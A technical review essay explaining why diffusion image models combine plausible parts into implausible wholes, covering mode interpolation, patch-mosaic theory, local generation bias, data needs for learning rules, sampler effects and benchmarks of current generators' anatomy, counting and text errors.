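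A picture with one square near the top and another near the bottom is a recombination error, because the training pictures have a square in either position but never in both. It is much less clear whether it is also a mode interpolation in the sense of the formula. Averaging the pixels of a picture with a square at the top and another with a square at the bottom gives two faint grey squares, but the model drew two solid ones.

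Aithal and colleagues locate the blending in the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that its middle layer computes from a picture, and acknowledge that it is not in the pixels. They plotted these representations with t-SNE, a method for showing long lists of numbers in two dimensions. The pictures with two squares formed a cluster between those with a square at the top and those with a square at the bottom.

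This is weak evidence. A t-SNE map keeps close neighbours together but does not preserve larger distances, so a cluster can appear between two others without being a blend of them. The formal definition also doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to averages of outputs. If we extend it to internal representations, we have to specify which one. Otherwise, almost any strange picture would count as a blend of two normal ones under some encoding, and the hypothesis would be very hard to refute.

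Later papers have changed the wording without solving this problem. *When to Lock Attention* (2026), on video editing, places the interpolation "in the representation space" but still applies the threshold to the density of the output itself. *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling* (2026) applies it to the density of a compressed code for the video, given the user's prompt. This specifies a representation, but density depends on the coordinates, so unless the threshold ε is exactly zero, a video could fall below it in one code and above it in another.

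Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*. Each of their training pictures contains one to three copies of a single kind of shape, so a picture that mixes kinds is an error. They used a separate network to compress the pictures into ten numbers, one of which controls the shape on the left. They varied this number, starting from a generated picture that mixed two kinds of shape, and measured the diffusion model's score at each step. The score was close to zero for mixed pictures, although it should push strongly against them. The smoothing hypothesis predicts this result, which was shown for at least one picture and one direction.

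Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. It still drew some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. This counts against the idea that models draw hands badly only because hands in ordinary photographs are small or partly hidden. The researchers call the extra fingers analogous to the repeated squares, but they don't identify which modes a six-fingered hand lies between. Triaridis and colleagues suggest that a hand with two thumbs could be a blend of a left hand and a right hand, though a hand with five fingers and no thumb doesn't fit that description. In a rival account, extra limbs result from the way networks assemble pictures from small patches.

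### Detecting errors from an unstable prediction

If a sample is caught between modes, the network's prediction of the final image should keep changing late in the process. Aithal and colleagues turned this into a detector. They record the predicted final image at each step between T₁ and T₂ and compute the variance:

Hal(x) = average over the steps of (prediction at that step − mean prediction)²

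A high value marks a probable error.

| Data | Errors removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three Gaussians | 95% | 98% |
| 25-mode grid | 96% | 95% |
| Simple Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

For hands, the authors labelled about 130 generated images, of which 88 had five fingers and 40 had too many or too few. At the rates in the table, the detector would discard 32 of the 40 incorrect images and about 17 of the 88 correct ones. About a tenth of the images it kept would have the wrong number of fingers.

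The choice of steps matters a great deal, according to the paper. It uses the last 15 steps for the three Gaussians and steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, for Simple Shapes, because the picture had usually settled by then. So the second square appears while the image is still mostly noise, whereas the smoothing measured in the Gaussians was strongest at the very end. Pictures differ in thousands of pixels, so their modes may separate earlier, but the paper doesn't test this.

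Independent tests of the detector gave conflicting results. Triaridis and colleagues searched for the best settings and discarded the 10% of images with the highest variance. This removed 18% of the errors on the original shapes dataset, 12% on their own dataset and 9% on hands. Discarding images at random would remove about 10%. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, found that the variance separated good hands from bad ones well in 128 images, after they chose the best range of steps. The detector's performance seems to depend on the model, the sampler and the tuning, so we shouldn't expect the original figures to carry over to other systems.

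### Training on a model's own outputs

Aithal and colleagues also trained a series of models, each only on the previous model's outputs. On the 25-mode grid, stray samples became training data for the next model, which produced more of them. By the twentieth generation, the modes had almost merged into one. In Simple Shapes, the share of pictures with a repeated shape grew roughly exponentially from 5%.

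Removing high-variance samples before each round slowed the growth in both cases, and worked better than removing samples at random. It also slowed the loss of quality on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Even imperfect filtering helps here, because later models cannot copy the errors it removes.

### Do the remedies support the explanation?

If smoothing causes the errors in pictures, making the score sharper should reduce them. Bhosale and colleagues added a penalty on smoothness to the training objective. One model's error rate fell from 29.5% to 3% on a shapes dataset and from 23% to 5% on hands. On chessboards, where an error is an illegal position, it fell only from 71% to 56%. On the Gaussian grid, where interpolation has an exact meaning, it barely fell, from 1.18% to 1.08%.

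Other methods intervene during sampling. Dynamic Guidance, from Triaridis and colleagues, uses a classifier to find the most probable mode at each step and pushes the sample towards it. In their tests, it removed more than 70% of the errors on shapes and 45% on hands. RODS, from Tian and colleagues, identifies places where the score changes abruptly and takes a more cautious step there. They report that it detected over 70% of bad samples and corrected more than 25%.

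Sobieski and colleagues propose instead that errors occur where the model lets an output vary in ways that real data do not. The local intrinsic dimension of an output is the number of independent ways it can change slightly and still look like something the model would produce. A hand can change its pose or skin tone, but not its number of fingers. An estimate of this dimension separated good hands from bad ones better than the variance detector did. They then built Intrinsic Quenching, a method that lowers the dimension during sampling, and compared it with the other methods. The table gives the error rates that human annotators found.

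| Sampling method | Hands | Simple Shapes | Gaussian grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 29.3% | 25.8% | 20.2% |
| Dynamic Guidance | 29.7% | 27.3% | 11.1% |
| RODS (curvature version) | 25.8% | 30.5% | 10.4% |
| Intrinsic Quenching | 9.0% | 9.4% | 8.9% |

Sobieski and colleagues designed the winning method and may have tuned the others less well. Even so, Dynamic Guidance and RODS roughly halved the errors on the grid, but did little or nothing for shapes and hands. The smoothness penalty helped a lot with pictures and hardly at all on the grid. If the errors in pictures were simply the grid errors in more dimensions, we would expect the same remedies to work on both.

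The success of Intrinsic Quenching does not establish the rival explanation either. The method also works on the grid, where the data already vary in both available dimensions and the model has no spurious direction to add. Sobieski and colleagues show that it also moves samples towards peaks of the model's density, which would reduce interpolation too. On Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, it cut the rate of malformed hands from 77% to 53% for a prompt chosen because it often produced them, though no single setting worked for every image.

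Without any smoothing, the exact score of a finite training set leads the sampler back to copies of the training examples. *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) shows in simple cases that a smoothed score instead produces new points between the training points, and studies this as a source of the models' creativity. Triaridis and colleagues likewise want to keep blends between skin tones and prevent only those between incompatible finger positions. The score has no label that distinguishes the two, so their method gets that information from classes that the researchers choose. Whether an output in a low-density region is an error or a discovery is a separate question.

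## Why do image models join patches that do not belong together?

The exact score only reproduces training pictures, so every new picture, good or bad, depends on some error in the learned score. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the errors of simple image networks to two restrictions. The network computes the score of each pixel from a small neighbourhood, and it treats all positions in the picture alike. They use these restrictions to derive formulas that predict, picture by picture, what a trained network will generate, including trousers with three legs.

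### Why the ideal score only copies

A noisy training picture consists of the original y, shrunk by a factor a, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². As the noise grows, σ² rises from 0 to 1 and a falls from 1 to 0. For a noisy picture x, the ideal score is

s(x) = (1/σ²) · Σ w(y | x) · (a·y − x)

where the sum runs over all the training pictures. Each term pulls x towards the shrunken version of one of them. The weight w(y | x) is the probability that x started out as y:

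w(y | x) = exp(−‖x − a·y‖² / 2σ²) / Σ exp(−‖x − a·y′‖² / 2σ²)

The sum in the denominator runs over the training pictures y′ and makes the weights add up to 1.

As x moves closer to one training picture, that picture's weight rises, which strengthens the pull towards it. Falling noise also shifts weight towards the nearest picture. Suppose the squared distance from x to one shrunken training picture is 4 less than to another. The nearer picture has about 7 times the weight of the other at σ² = 1, and about 485 million times the weight at σ² = 0.1. By the end, one picture has practically all the weight, and the model outputs a copy of it.

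### Two restrictions on the score

Kamb and Ganguli studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in a picture. The network therefore computes the score of pixel i from x[A], the contents of a neighbourhood A around that pixel. The best approximation to the ideal score under this restriction, in the sense of least mean squared error, is

sᵢ(x) = (1/σ²) · Σ w(y[A] | x[A]) · (a·yᵢ − xᵢ)

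The local score differs from the ideal score only in its weights, which are calculated by comparing patches instead of whole pictures. Under the ideal score, all pixels share one set of weights and move towards the same training picture, but under the local score each pixel has its own weights, so distant pixels can move towards different training pictures.

The derivation also shows that the local score is the gradient of the log marginal density of the patch. At any one step, a perfectly trained local model therefore has exactly the information in the marginal distributions of its patches. As the parity example showed, these marginals can leave the rule for the whole completely undetermined. However, because neighbourhoods overlap, some information can still spread across the picture over many steps.

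The second restriction is equivariance: shifting the input picture shifts the network's output by the same amount. When Kamb and Ganguli impose both restrictions, the sum runs over every patch p in every training picture, wherever it occurs:

sᵢ(x) = (1/σ²) · Σ w(p | x[A]) · (a·p₀ − xᵢ)

Here p₀ is the pixel at the centre of the patch. The table shows what each version of the score can produce.

| Score | What the model can draw |
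|---|---|
| Ideal | Exact copies of training pictures |
| Equivariant | Training pictures, possibly shifted |
| Local | Mixtures of patches from different pictures, each in its original position |
| Equivariant and local | Mixtures of patches from any picture, in any position |

The last two rows correspond to the two earlier definitions of a part, by content at a fixed position or by content alone. A purely local model trained on aligned portraits would not put an eye in the middle of the chin, but an equivariant model might.

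Real networks fall between these two cases because they usually surround the picture with a border of zeros. Near an edge, the zeros indicate a pixel's position, so edge patches match only edge patches and corner patches match only corner patches. Kamb and Ganguli account for this effect in their formulas.

### What the finished picture looks like

Their main theorem applies to images generated with any of the local scores. If the image and its rate of change both converge as the noise vanishes, each finished pixel equals the centre pixel of the training patch closest to its neighbourhood.

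The proof follows from letting the noise go to zero. The factor in front of the sum then grows without limit, so the pixel can converge only if the sum goes to zero. In the same limit, the closest patch gets all the weight, and the sum reduces to the difference between that patch's centre and the pixel. The pixel must therefore equal the patch's centre.

Kamb and Ganguli illustrate the theorem with a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white. The ideal score can reproduce only these two. With neighbourhoods of 3×3 pixels, the only training patches are all black or all white, and a neighbourhood is closer to the patch whose colour fills at least five of its nine pixels. Every finished pixel must therefore have the majority colour of the 3×3 block around it.

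Many pictures satisfy this condition. Horizontal stripes work if each is at least two pixels thick, because at least six of the nine pixels in the block around a pixel at a stripe's edge then have that pixel's colour. If the picture is 32×32 and its edges wrap around, horizontal stripes give 4,870,846 valid pictures, including the two originals. A white square on a black background fails because the block around each corner pixel of the square contains at most four white pixels.

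Kamb and Ganguli call the results locally consistent patch mosaics, but the consistency is looser than the name suggests. Their theorem requires each pixel to match the centre of the training patch that its neighbourhood most resembles. The rest of the neighbourhood need not match that patch exactly, so a mosaic can have seams that no training picture contains. If the two training pictures make up the whole true distribution, a striped picture, for example, is a recombination error when the parts are single pixels, but not when they are 3×3 blocks, because blocks of mixed colour never occur in the training set.

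### Comparing the formulas with trained networks

To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two kinds of convolutional network, a ResNet and a UNet, on four standard sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), animals and vehicles (CIFAR10), and celebrity faces (CelebA). The ResNet can use a window of at most 17×17 pixels, while the UNet can in principle use the whole 32×32 image.

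The window a network uses shrinks during generation, from a large part of the picture to about 3×3 pixels. The theory does not predict the window's size, so the researchers fitted it separately for each step. They then started the network and the formulas from the same 100 samples of noise and compared the finished pictures pixel by pixel. The table gives the median r² (1 is a perfect match) for the better of the two local formulas and for the ideal score, which always copies a training picture.

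| Pictures | Network | Local formula | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Digits | UNet | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Clothing | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Clothing | UNet | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| CIFAR10 | UNet | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Faces | UNet | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The CIFAR10 results are the most informative because copies of training pictures match the UNet's output poorly there, while the local formula still matches it closely. Pictures of clothing look so much alike that even a copy of a training picture matches the output fairly well. Fitting the patch sizes helped the theory somewhat, but all the pictures share the same few sizes, which cannot encode the details of any one picture.

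The networks used 150 sampling steps in these comparisons and the formulas used 20. When both used 20, the medians ranged from 0.81 to 0.94. Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference.

The formula without equivariance fitted better only for the faces generated by the UNet. Eyes and mouths occupy similar positions throughout that collection, and the UNet's window is large enough to determine a pixel's position. The ResNet's window is too small for this, and its faces were less well structured. The image border also matters. When the researchers removed it by making the edges wrap around, networks trained on digits produced something closer to a texture than to separate digits.

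### Three-legged trousers

The networks trained on clothing drew trousers with too many or too few legs, tops with three sleeves and shoes with more than one toe. In the examples that Kamb and Ganguli show, the formulas reproduced these errors when given the same noise.

Their explanation is that the patches are too small late in generation. During roughly the last 30% of the process, each patch is less than about five pixels wide. Two regions several pixels apart may each be turning into a trouser leg, and neither computation includes the total number of legs. Each leg looks right within its own patch, and the extra one is visible only in a patch wide enough to show them all.

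Patches are much larger early in generation, so the explanation works only if the number of legs is still undecided when the patches shrink. The matching examples suggest this but don't establish it. A direct test would keep the patches large until the end and count the remaining extra legs.

The theory also fits the Simple Shapes experiment better than pixel blending does, because a patch mosaic can contain two solid squares.

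### What attention adds

Most large image generators also contain self-attention layers, which break the assumption of locality by letting the computation at each position use information from every other position. Kamb and Ganguli nevertheless compared their formula with an existing UNet that had self-attention and had been trained on CIFAR10. The median r² was 0.77 for their formula and 0.48 for the ideal score.

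Some of that network's pictures were incoherent and closely resembled the predicted mosaic. Others showed a recognisable object and looked little like the prediction. In the largest group, the network turned something close to the predicted mosaic into a coherent object, often by separating a foreground object from the background and smoothing the rest. The theory therefore explains part of what such a network does, but not how attention makes the object coherent.

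In *Origins of Creativity in Attention Based Diffusion Models* (2025), Finn, Keller and colleagues studied this with much simpler pictures. Each picture has four quadrants, and each quadrant contains a pair of colours. There are three ways to split four colours into two pairs, such as red with green and yellow with blue, and each training picture uses the same split in all four quadrants. A picture that combines a red-green quadrant with a red-yellow one is a recombination error, because both quadrants occur in training pictures but never in the same one.

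| Method | Pictures with a consistent pairing |
|---|---|
| Colour pairs chosen at random | 5.4% |
| Convolutional network | 10.9% |
| The same network with one attention layer | 64.0% |

Attention helps, although more than a third of the pictures still broke the rule. To explain the improvement, Finn and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified kind of attention. The formula pulls each patch towards similar patches in the training set and towards the most closely related patch in the current picture. The derivation assumes that one patch carries no information about the others, but in these pictures one quadrant determines the pairing in all four, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the formula that attention helps.

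### Where locality comes from

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes mainly from the training images rather than from convolution. Nearby pixels are strongly correlated in ordinary photographs, so even the best linear denoiser, which has no convolutional structure, relies mostly on them. For specialised image collections, the denoiser relies on a very different pattern of pixels. A denoising formula built from these correlations matched trained networks better than earlier formulas did. Changing the architecture may therefore not be enough to prevent patch errors.

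*Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* reaches a similar conclusion by combining many local denoisers into one that closely imitates trained networks. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) extends the account to diffusion models for discrete data and leaves attention to future work.

*Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions* (2025) argues that local denoising is good enough when a patch is nearly independent of the rest of the picture, given its immediate surroundings. This resembles the earlier condition for checking only the parts, that q factorises over overlapping groups. Pictures of trousers do not meet the criterion, because whether a leg belongs in one place depends on how many legs there are elsewhere.

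### How often do current generators make these errors?

The formulas describe small networks and small pictures. For current generators, the best evidence comes from studies in which people inspected the output, and the results depend heavily on the content of the prompts.

In *When Composition Doesn't Add Up* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), participants examined 600 pictures from three leading generators, Midjourney, Imagen and FLUX. The prompts described complicated scenes with several interacting people or objects. Most participants found no defect in only 18 of the roughly 300 pictures showing people or hands, compared with 136 of the pictures of objects and scenes. Defects also included unnatural style and unreadable text, so these figures overstate the number of anatomical errors, but the difference between the two groups is large.

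Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, looked only at anatomical errors. They had a language model generate 500 prompts covering individual body parts, gestures, contact between people and objects, and whole-body poses. Human raters found errors in 45.2% of pictures from FLUX.1-dev (2024) and 97.5% of those from SDXL (2023), both open models. On an independent set of descriptions of dancers, acrobats and actors, an automatic judge found errors in 22.3% of the FLUX.1-dev pictures.

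The same researchers reduced the errors by training on pairs of nearly identical pictures in which only one had a damaged hand, face or limb. FLUX.1-dev's error rate on the 500 prompts fell from 45.2% to 26.8%. The rate can be much lower when a system receives more guidance. *PoseDreamer* (2026) specifies the pose in advance and filters the results, and 3 of the 100 pictures inspected had faulty hands.

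*PhyMotion* (2026) reports that an automatic judge found severe anatomical distortions in 2.7% of 3,000 generated video clips. Some standard measures of video quality miss such errors. In an example from *HuM-Eval* (2026), a man has an extra arm, but two widely used measures give the clip near-perfect scores because its lighting and texture are realistic.

Wrong counts are a related problem, but many of them are not recombination errors. A picture of five chairs can be realistic and still be wrong because the user asked for six. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent open models, Qwen-Image-2512 and FLUX.2-dev, with requests for two to six objects or parts, such as chairs, drawers or the leaflets of a clover. People first screened out pictures they could not count reliably, including those with merged or malformed objects. Most kinds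 of object passed at high rates. For traffic lights, 87.8% of the Qwen-Image-2512 pictures passed, but only 15.6% of those from FLUX.2-dev. Automatic judges often disagreed with people about individual pictures. GPT-5.5, since superseded, gave the right number of leaflets for only about 60% of the clover pictures that people could count.

Image models do worse when asked for larger numbers of objects. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for up to 100 objects. On a scale where 1 means an exact count, the best commercial system scored below 0.75 for requests of up to 25 and no higher than 0.16 for requests above 75. Some of the commercial systems' pictures date from early 2025, and people often disagreed about the counts in the most crowded pictures.

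Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects merge when a model places them without coordination. If a picture has room for M separate objects, and each of n requested objects lands in a random place, the expected number of occupied places is

M · [1 − (1 − 1/M)ⁿ]

With room for 100 objects, the model predicts an average of 9.6 objects when 10 are requested, 39.5 when 50 are requested and 63.4 when 100 are requested. It also predicts that prompts for a regular grid should do better, and they did better than the other layout instructions tested. It cannot explain pictures with more objects than requested.

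For *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) asked five open models for pictures of 12 to 30 objects. People counted exactly the requested number in only 0% to 21% of the pictures. Yue and Vance then changed the prompt while keeping the starting noise fixed. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the five models, replacing "twelve" with "twenty-five" kept the general layout but changed the number of objects, with no consistent increase or decrease.

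Replacing only the fine detail of the starting noise preserved the layout about as well and changed the count two-thirds as much. We would expect this if the presence of an object were determined separately in each small region. It isn't a direct test of the patch theory, because the model uses attention and the fine noise is present from the first step. But when Yue and Vance supplied the arrangement by starting the same model from a noisy grid of the requested objects, it drew the right number in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% when only the prompt gave the number.

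## Why does training learn the parts before the rule that joins them?

The convolutional networks that Kamb and Ganguli studied had to work patch by patch. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of error in networks whose output at any point can depend on the whole picture. These networks soon drew clear brackets, digits and letters, but combined them in ways that broke the rules of the training data. Lu and colleagues call this local generation bias and argue that it comes from how the networks learn, since it appears in several architectures.

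### Brackets and digit sums

They trained two kinds of network, a UNet with attention layers and a diffusion transformer (DiT). The DiT cuts the picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others.

In the first test, each picture showed a row of left and right brackets, with an even number of each. A random row satisfies this parity rule half the time. For rows of 8 brackets, the training set contained half of all valid rows. For rows of 16, it contained 5%, or about 1,600 of 32,768.

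With 16 brackets, the UNet learned to draw the brackets clearly, but throughout training its pictures followed the rule no more often than chance. With 8 brackets, it eventually began to reproduce rows from the training set, but a quarter of its pictures still broke the rule.

The second test used the puzzle in which two rows of two digits have equal sums. Lu and colleagues held back 200 of the 670 valid combinations and trained on the rest. After training, about 90% of the DiT's pictures and 20.6% of the UNet's had equal sums, compared with 6.7% for random digits. Almost all of these repeated combinations from the training set, and fewer than 0.5% of each network's pictures were both valid and new.

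Random digits would do better than that, since they produce one of the 200 held-out combinations 2% of the time. Perhaps many of the UNet's errors were near copies of training examples. Changing one digit of a valid combination always breaks the rule, so making a new valid combination requires changing at least two digits in a way that still satisfies the rule.

### Measuring local dependence

To find out whether the networks drew each symbol separately, Lu and colleagues measured how much the output in one symbol's region, R, depends on the input in the same region. Let J(x) be the table of derivatives of every output value in R with respect to every input pixel, and let J_R(x) be the part of that table for input pixels inside R. The Local Dependency Ratio is

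LDR(R) = average over noisy pictures x of ‖J_R(x)‖² / ‖J(x)‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A ratio of 1 means that the network computes the symbol from its own region alone. If four regions of equal size all mattered equally, the ratio would be 1/4.

For the top-left digit, the UNet's ratio stayed above 0.75 throughout training. The DiT's ratio also started high but fell between about 30,000 and 50,000 training steps, just as the share of correct sums rose.

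A network can have a low ratio without learning the rule, because copying a whole picture also requires coordination between its regions. The DiT's ratio, for example, fell as it memorised the training set. In a third test, every closing bracket had to match an earlier opening one. The UNet's ratio fell there too, but the network also produced valid rows it had not seen in training. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the strong correlations between brackets under that rule.

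Nor is a high ratio always a fault. In the earlier notation, where a noisy picture x is a·y plus noise of standard deviation σ, the best possible prediction of the noise is

(x − a·E[y | x]) / σ

where E[y | x] is the average clean picture given the noisy one. Each pixel's own value enters directly through the first term, and the other pixels matter only through the second. Near the start of generation a is close to zero and the second term almost vanishes, so even a perfect model has a ratio close to 1.

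This weakens the evidence from large public models. Lu and colleagues estimated the ratio for FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 while the models drew "A blackboard with formulas". For FLUX.1-dev, the ratio fell from 0.93 at the start to 0.80 with ten of the fifty steps left, and for Stable Diffusion 3.5 it fell from 0.97 to 0.45. The starting values would be high for any good model. The later values are more informative, but we can't tell whether they are too high without knowing the ideal ratio at those steps. The DiT result is stronger evidence because it compares the same network at different points in training, at the same noise levels.

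Lu and colleagues also trained a UNet on pictures of 1,000 common English words, and another on common Chinese characters. Both networks first drew blurred shapes, then malformed text, and finally copies of the training pictures. In the middle stage, the English network produced "profesing", "pubility" and "Amerenal", and the Chinese one combined real components into characters that don't exist. The ratio was high in that stage and fell as copying began. But "pubility" ends like "ability" or "possibility", so the network wasn't choosing each letter independently. It had already learned how several neighbouring letters go together, though not which complete words exist.

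### Why gradient descent can ignore the other symbols

Lu and colleagues explain the bias mathematically for a two-layer network and symbols that are either +1 or −1. They assume that both values are equally likely for each symbol and that any two symbols are independent. Parity on three or more symbols satisfies both assumptions.

Let M be the set of networks that compute the output for each symbol from that symbol's own noisy value and nothing else. The first theorem is that gradient descent, in the idealised form with infinitely small steps and unlimited data, never leaves M once it is there. For the weight that would connect the noisy value of another symbol, xₖ, to the output for symbol i, the gradient is an average of the form E[g·xₖ], where g depends only on symbol i and its noise. Because the two symbols are independent,

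E[g·xₖ] = E[g] · E[xₖ] = 0

The last step holds because xₖ averages to zero. Training therefore never pushes the network to use symbol k, even though using all the symbols together would lower the loss.

The second theorem is that a wide network with very small random starting weights approaches M early in training. Units that respond to symbol i alone grow exponentially faster than the others and soon dominate the output for that symbol. The proof replaces the loss with an approximation that is accurate only while the network's output is small, so it applies only to early training.

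A network that comes close to M without entering it can still move away from it. When Lu and colleagues trained such a network on 8 and 16 symbols, its loss fell in three steps as it found the best linear function, then the best function of the symbol's own value, and finally the optimal solution. The theory is therefore better evidence for a long delay in learning the rule than for a permanent failure to learn it.

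We can see why the delay might grow with the number of symbols by writing out the exact answer for parity. Let tⱼ, between −1 and 1, be the best estimate of symbol j from its own region alone, so that 0.5 means a 75% chance of +1. The best estimate of the first symbol from the whole noisy picture is

E[y₁ | x] = (t₁ + t₂·t₃·…·tₙ) / (1 + t₁·t₂·…·tₙ)

The best prediction a network in M can make is t₁. The other symbols contribute only through their product. If each is 75% certain, this product is about 0.008 for a row of 8 and 0.00003 for a row of 16, so using the rule hardly improves the prediction until nearly all the other symbols are clear. This fits the worse result for 16 brackets, although that network also trained on a much smaller share of the valid rows.

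### The digits are not independent

Lu and colleagues also use independence to explain the high ratios in the digit puzzle. But independence holds only roughly there, and the departure from it is large enough to undermine their explanation.

The top digits are s₁ and s₂, and the bottom digits are s₃ and s₄. The rule s₁ + s₂ = s₃ + s₄ means that s₄ − s₂ equals s₁ − s₃, so a given pair (s₁, s₃) occurs in 10 − |s₁ − s₃| valid combinations. In the left column, a pair of equal digits occurs in ten combinations, but a 0 above a 9 occurs in only one. The correlation is 1/3 between s₁ and s₃, or any other two digits from different rows, and −1/3 between two digits in the same row.

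These correlations are enough to enforce the rule. Let D = s₁ + s₂ − s₃ − s₄, which is zero in every valid picture. If each digit has variance v, the variance of D is

4v − (4/3)v − (8/3)v = 0

where the second term comes from the two pairs within rows and the third from the four pairs across rows. A generator that matched the digits' averages, variances and pairwise correlations exactly would also have a D with average zero and variance zero, so it would never break the rule. Checking only which pairs are possible rules out nothing, but the frequencies of the pairs are enough to enforce equal sums, whereas in parity they carry no information about the rule.

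The theorem therefore can't explain the failures on digit sums, since the gradient there does push the networks to use the other digits. The measurements still show that the networks relied mainly on local information, but the reason is unknown. One possibility is that a network must learn to recognise handwritten digits through noise before it can use the correlations between their values. Another is that, with only 470 combinations to learn, memorising them lowers the training loss as effectively as learning the rule.

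### How much data does a rule need?

Other work supports the idea that networks learn simple statistics first. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from small photographs. For about the first 1,000 training steps, it worked equally well on real photographs and on artificial pictures that matched them only in their averages and pairwise correlations. After that it did better on the real ones, so it had begun to use more complicated patterns.

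Bardone and colleagues prove a similar result for a simplified network and data with d dimensions. The network needs a number of examples proportional to d to learn pairwise structure, but at least on the order of d³ to learn fourth-order structure, which appears only when we consider four values together. If d is 100, that means hundreds of examples for the first and millions for the second. The network doesn't need the extra examples if the two kinds of structure have correlated hidden causes, because learning the pairwise structure then leads it to the fourth-order structure. This can't happen with parity, which has no lower-order structure.

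Most real data are more like a grammar, in which letters form words and words form sentences. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025), in *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, studied an artificial grammar with several levels. Each hidden symbol can expand into any of m equally likely short strings of symbols on the level below. A network can discover that two strings are interchangeable because they occur in the same contexts. To do so, it must detect correlations between a visible symbol and groups of symbols elsewhere, and these correlations are weaker at higher levels.

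With v symbols in the vocabulary, the typical correlation at level ℓ is about 1/√(v³·m^(ℓ+2)). In a training set of P examples, random fluctuations are about 1/√(v²·m·P). The correlation stands out from the fluctuations once P reaches about

P ≈ v·m^(ℓ+1)

so each further level needs m times as much data. If every symbol has ten expansions, a network that has just enough data for one level needs ten times as much for the next. In experiments, the accuracy of trained networks grew with the data at the predicted rate. Networks with an intermediate amount of data produced strings that were correct locally but not as a whole. With enough data they followed the rules at every level, and Favero and colleagues checked that they were not simply copying.

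The same order appeared in ordinary text. After 10⁹ tokens of training, a diffusion model for language wrote "I sort came to smile around, because I was in China okay". After 10¹⁰ tokens, its text stayed coherent over longer stretches. An image model learned textures first, then parts of objects and finally whole scenes. With data of this kind, models go through a stage of training in which they combine plausible parts into an implausible whole, and more data moves the errors from small details to larger structures.

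The precision of a rule also matters. In *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?*, Han, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models on four sets of simple pictures, each with a coarse rule and a fine one. One set shows the sun, a pole and the pole's shadow. The coarse rule is that the sun and the shadow are on opposite sides of the pole, and the fine rule is that the sun, the top of the pole and the tip of the shadow lie on a straight line.

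Between 25% and 42% of the generated pictures lacked a necessary element or were otherwise unusable. Among the rest, Han and colleagues found only one violation of a coarse rule across all four sets. The models had therefore learned to avoid recombination errors such as putting the sun and a shadow on the same side, even though the two objects are far apart. The models followed the fine rules only approximately, with the r² of the relation falling from close to 1 in the training pictures to between 0.57 and 0.85 in the generated ones. Steering the models with a classifier trained to recognise the fine rules raised the lowest value only to 0.67.

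In the sun pictures, only 10 outputs came within 1% of the exact proportions, but that test is very strict for pictures 32 pixels wide, where a one-pixel error changes any length by at least 3%. Unlike a wrong digit, which makes a whole sum wrong, these errors can also be slight, such as a shadow that is a little too long.

Han and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network's error on such rules never shrinks to zero. However, their network processes each patch separately, so it could not represent the rule however it was trained. The theorem describes a limit of that architecture and lends little support to the claim that training causes the bias.

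### Errors that come from the sampler

Sampling can also introduce errors, as it did on the grid of Gaussians, so a broken rule in a finished picture doesn't prove that the network failed to learn the rule.

In Sudoku, for example, every row, column and block must contain each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. In *Spatial Reasoning with Denoising Models*, Wewer, Pogodzinski and colleagues (2025) trained a standard diffusion model on Sudoku grids of handwritten digits. The digits it drew looked realistic, but it solved almost none of the hard puzzles. A related model that filled in cells one after another, starting with those where its predictions were most certain, solved more than half.

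Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026), in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, tested a different sampler on the same trained network. At each step, the standard sampler combines the network's prediction of the finished grid with part of the current noisy grid, so a wrong digit from an early step tends to persist. Their sampler keeps only the prediction and adds fresh noise to it. This raised the share of valid solutions to puzzles with 21 clues from 31% to 95%. Training the network to correct noisy versions of its own predictions also raised the share, to 87% with the standard sampler.

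So the network had learned most of the rule, but the samples from the standard sampler didn't show it. This is consistent with the theorem about parity, because a Sudoku error always produces a pair of equal digits, whereas a parity error can't be detected by looking at pairs. But it means that error rates alone are a poor measure of what a network has learned. The Local Dependency Ratio avoids this problem because it measures the network directly. For the networks trained on digit sums, running them with the alternative sampler would show how much of their error came from sampling.

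### How well do current models draw text?

In 2025, misspelled signs and posters were among the most familiar errors of image generators. In examples from Lu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3.5 wrote "nott" and "quesstion" when asked for a line from *Hamlet*. The best models of late 2026 rarely make such mistakes.

*UltraText Bench* (2026) tests 24 systems on 432 prompts in English and Chinese, each with 278 to 5,230 characters of text to place in a scene. An automatic judge rates each picture from 0 to 100 on fidelity (whether the text is correct and complete) and clarity (whether it is sharp and legible).

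| Model | Fidelity | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
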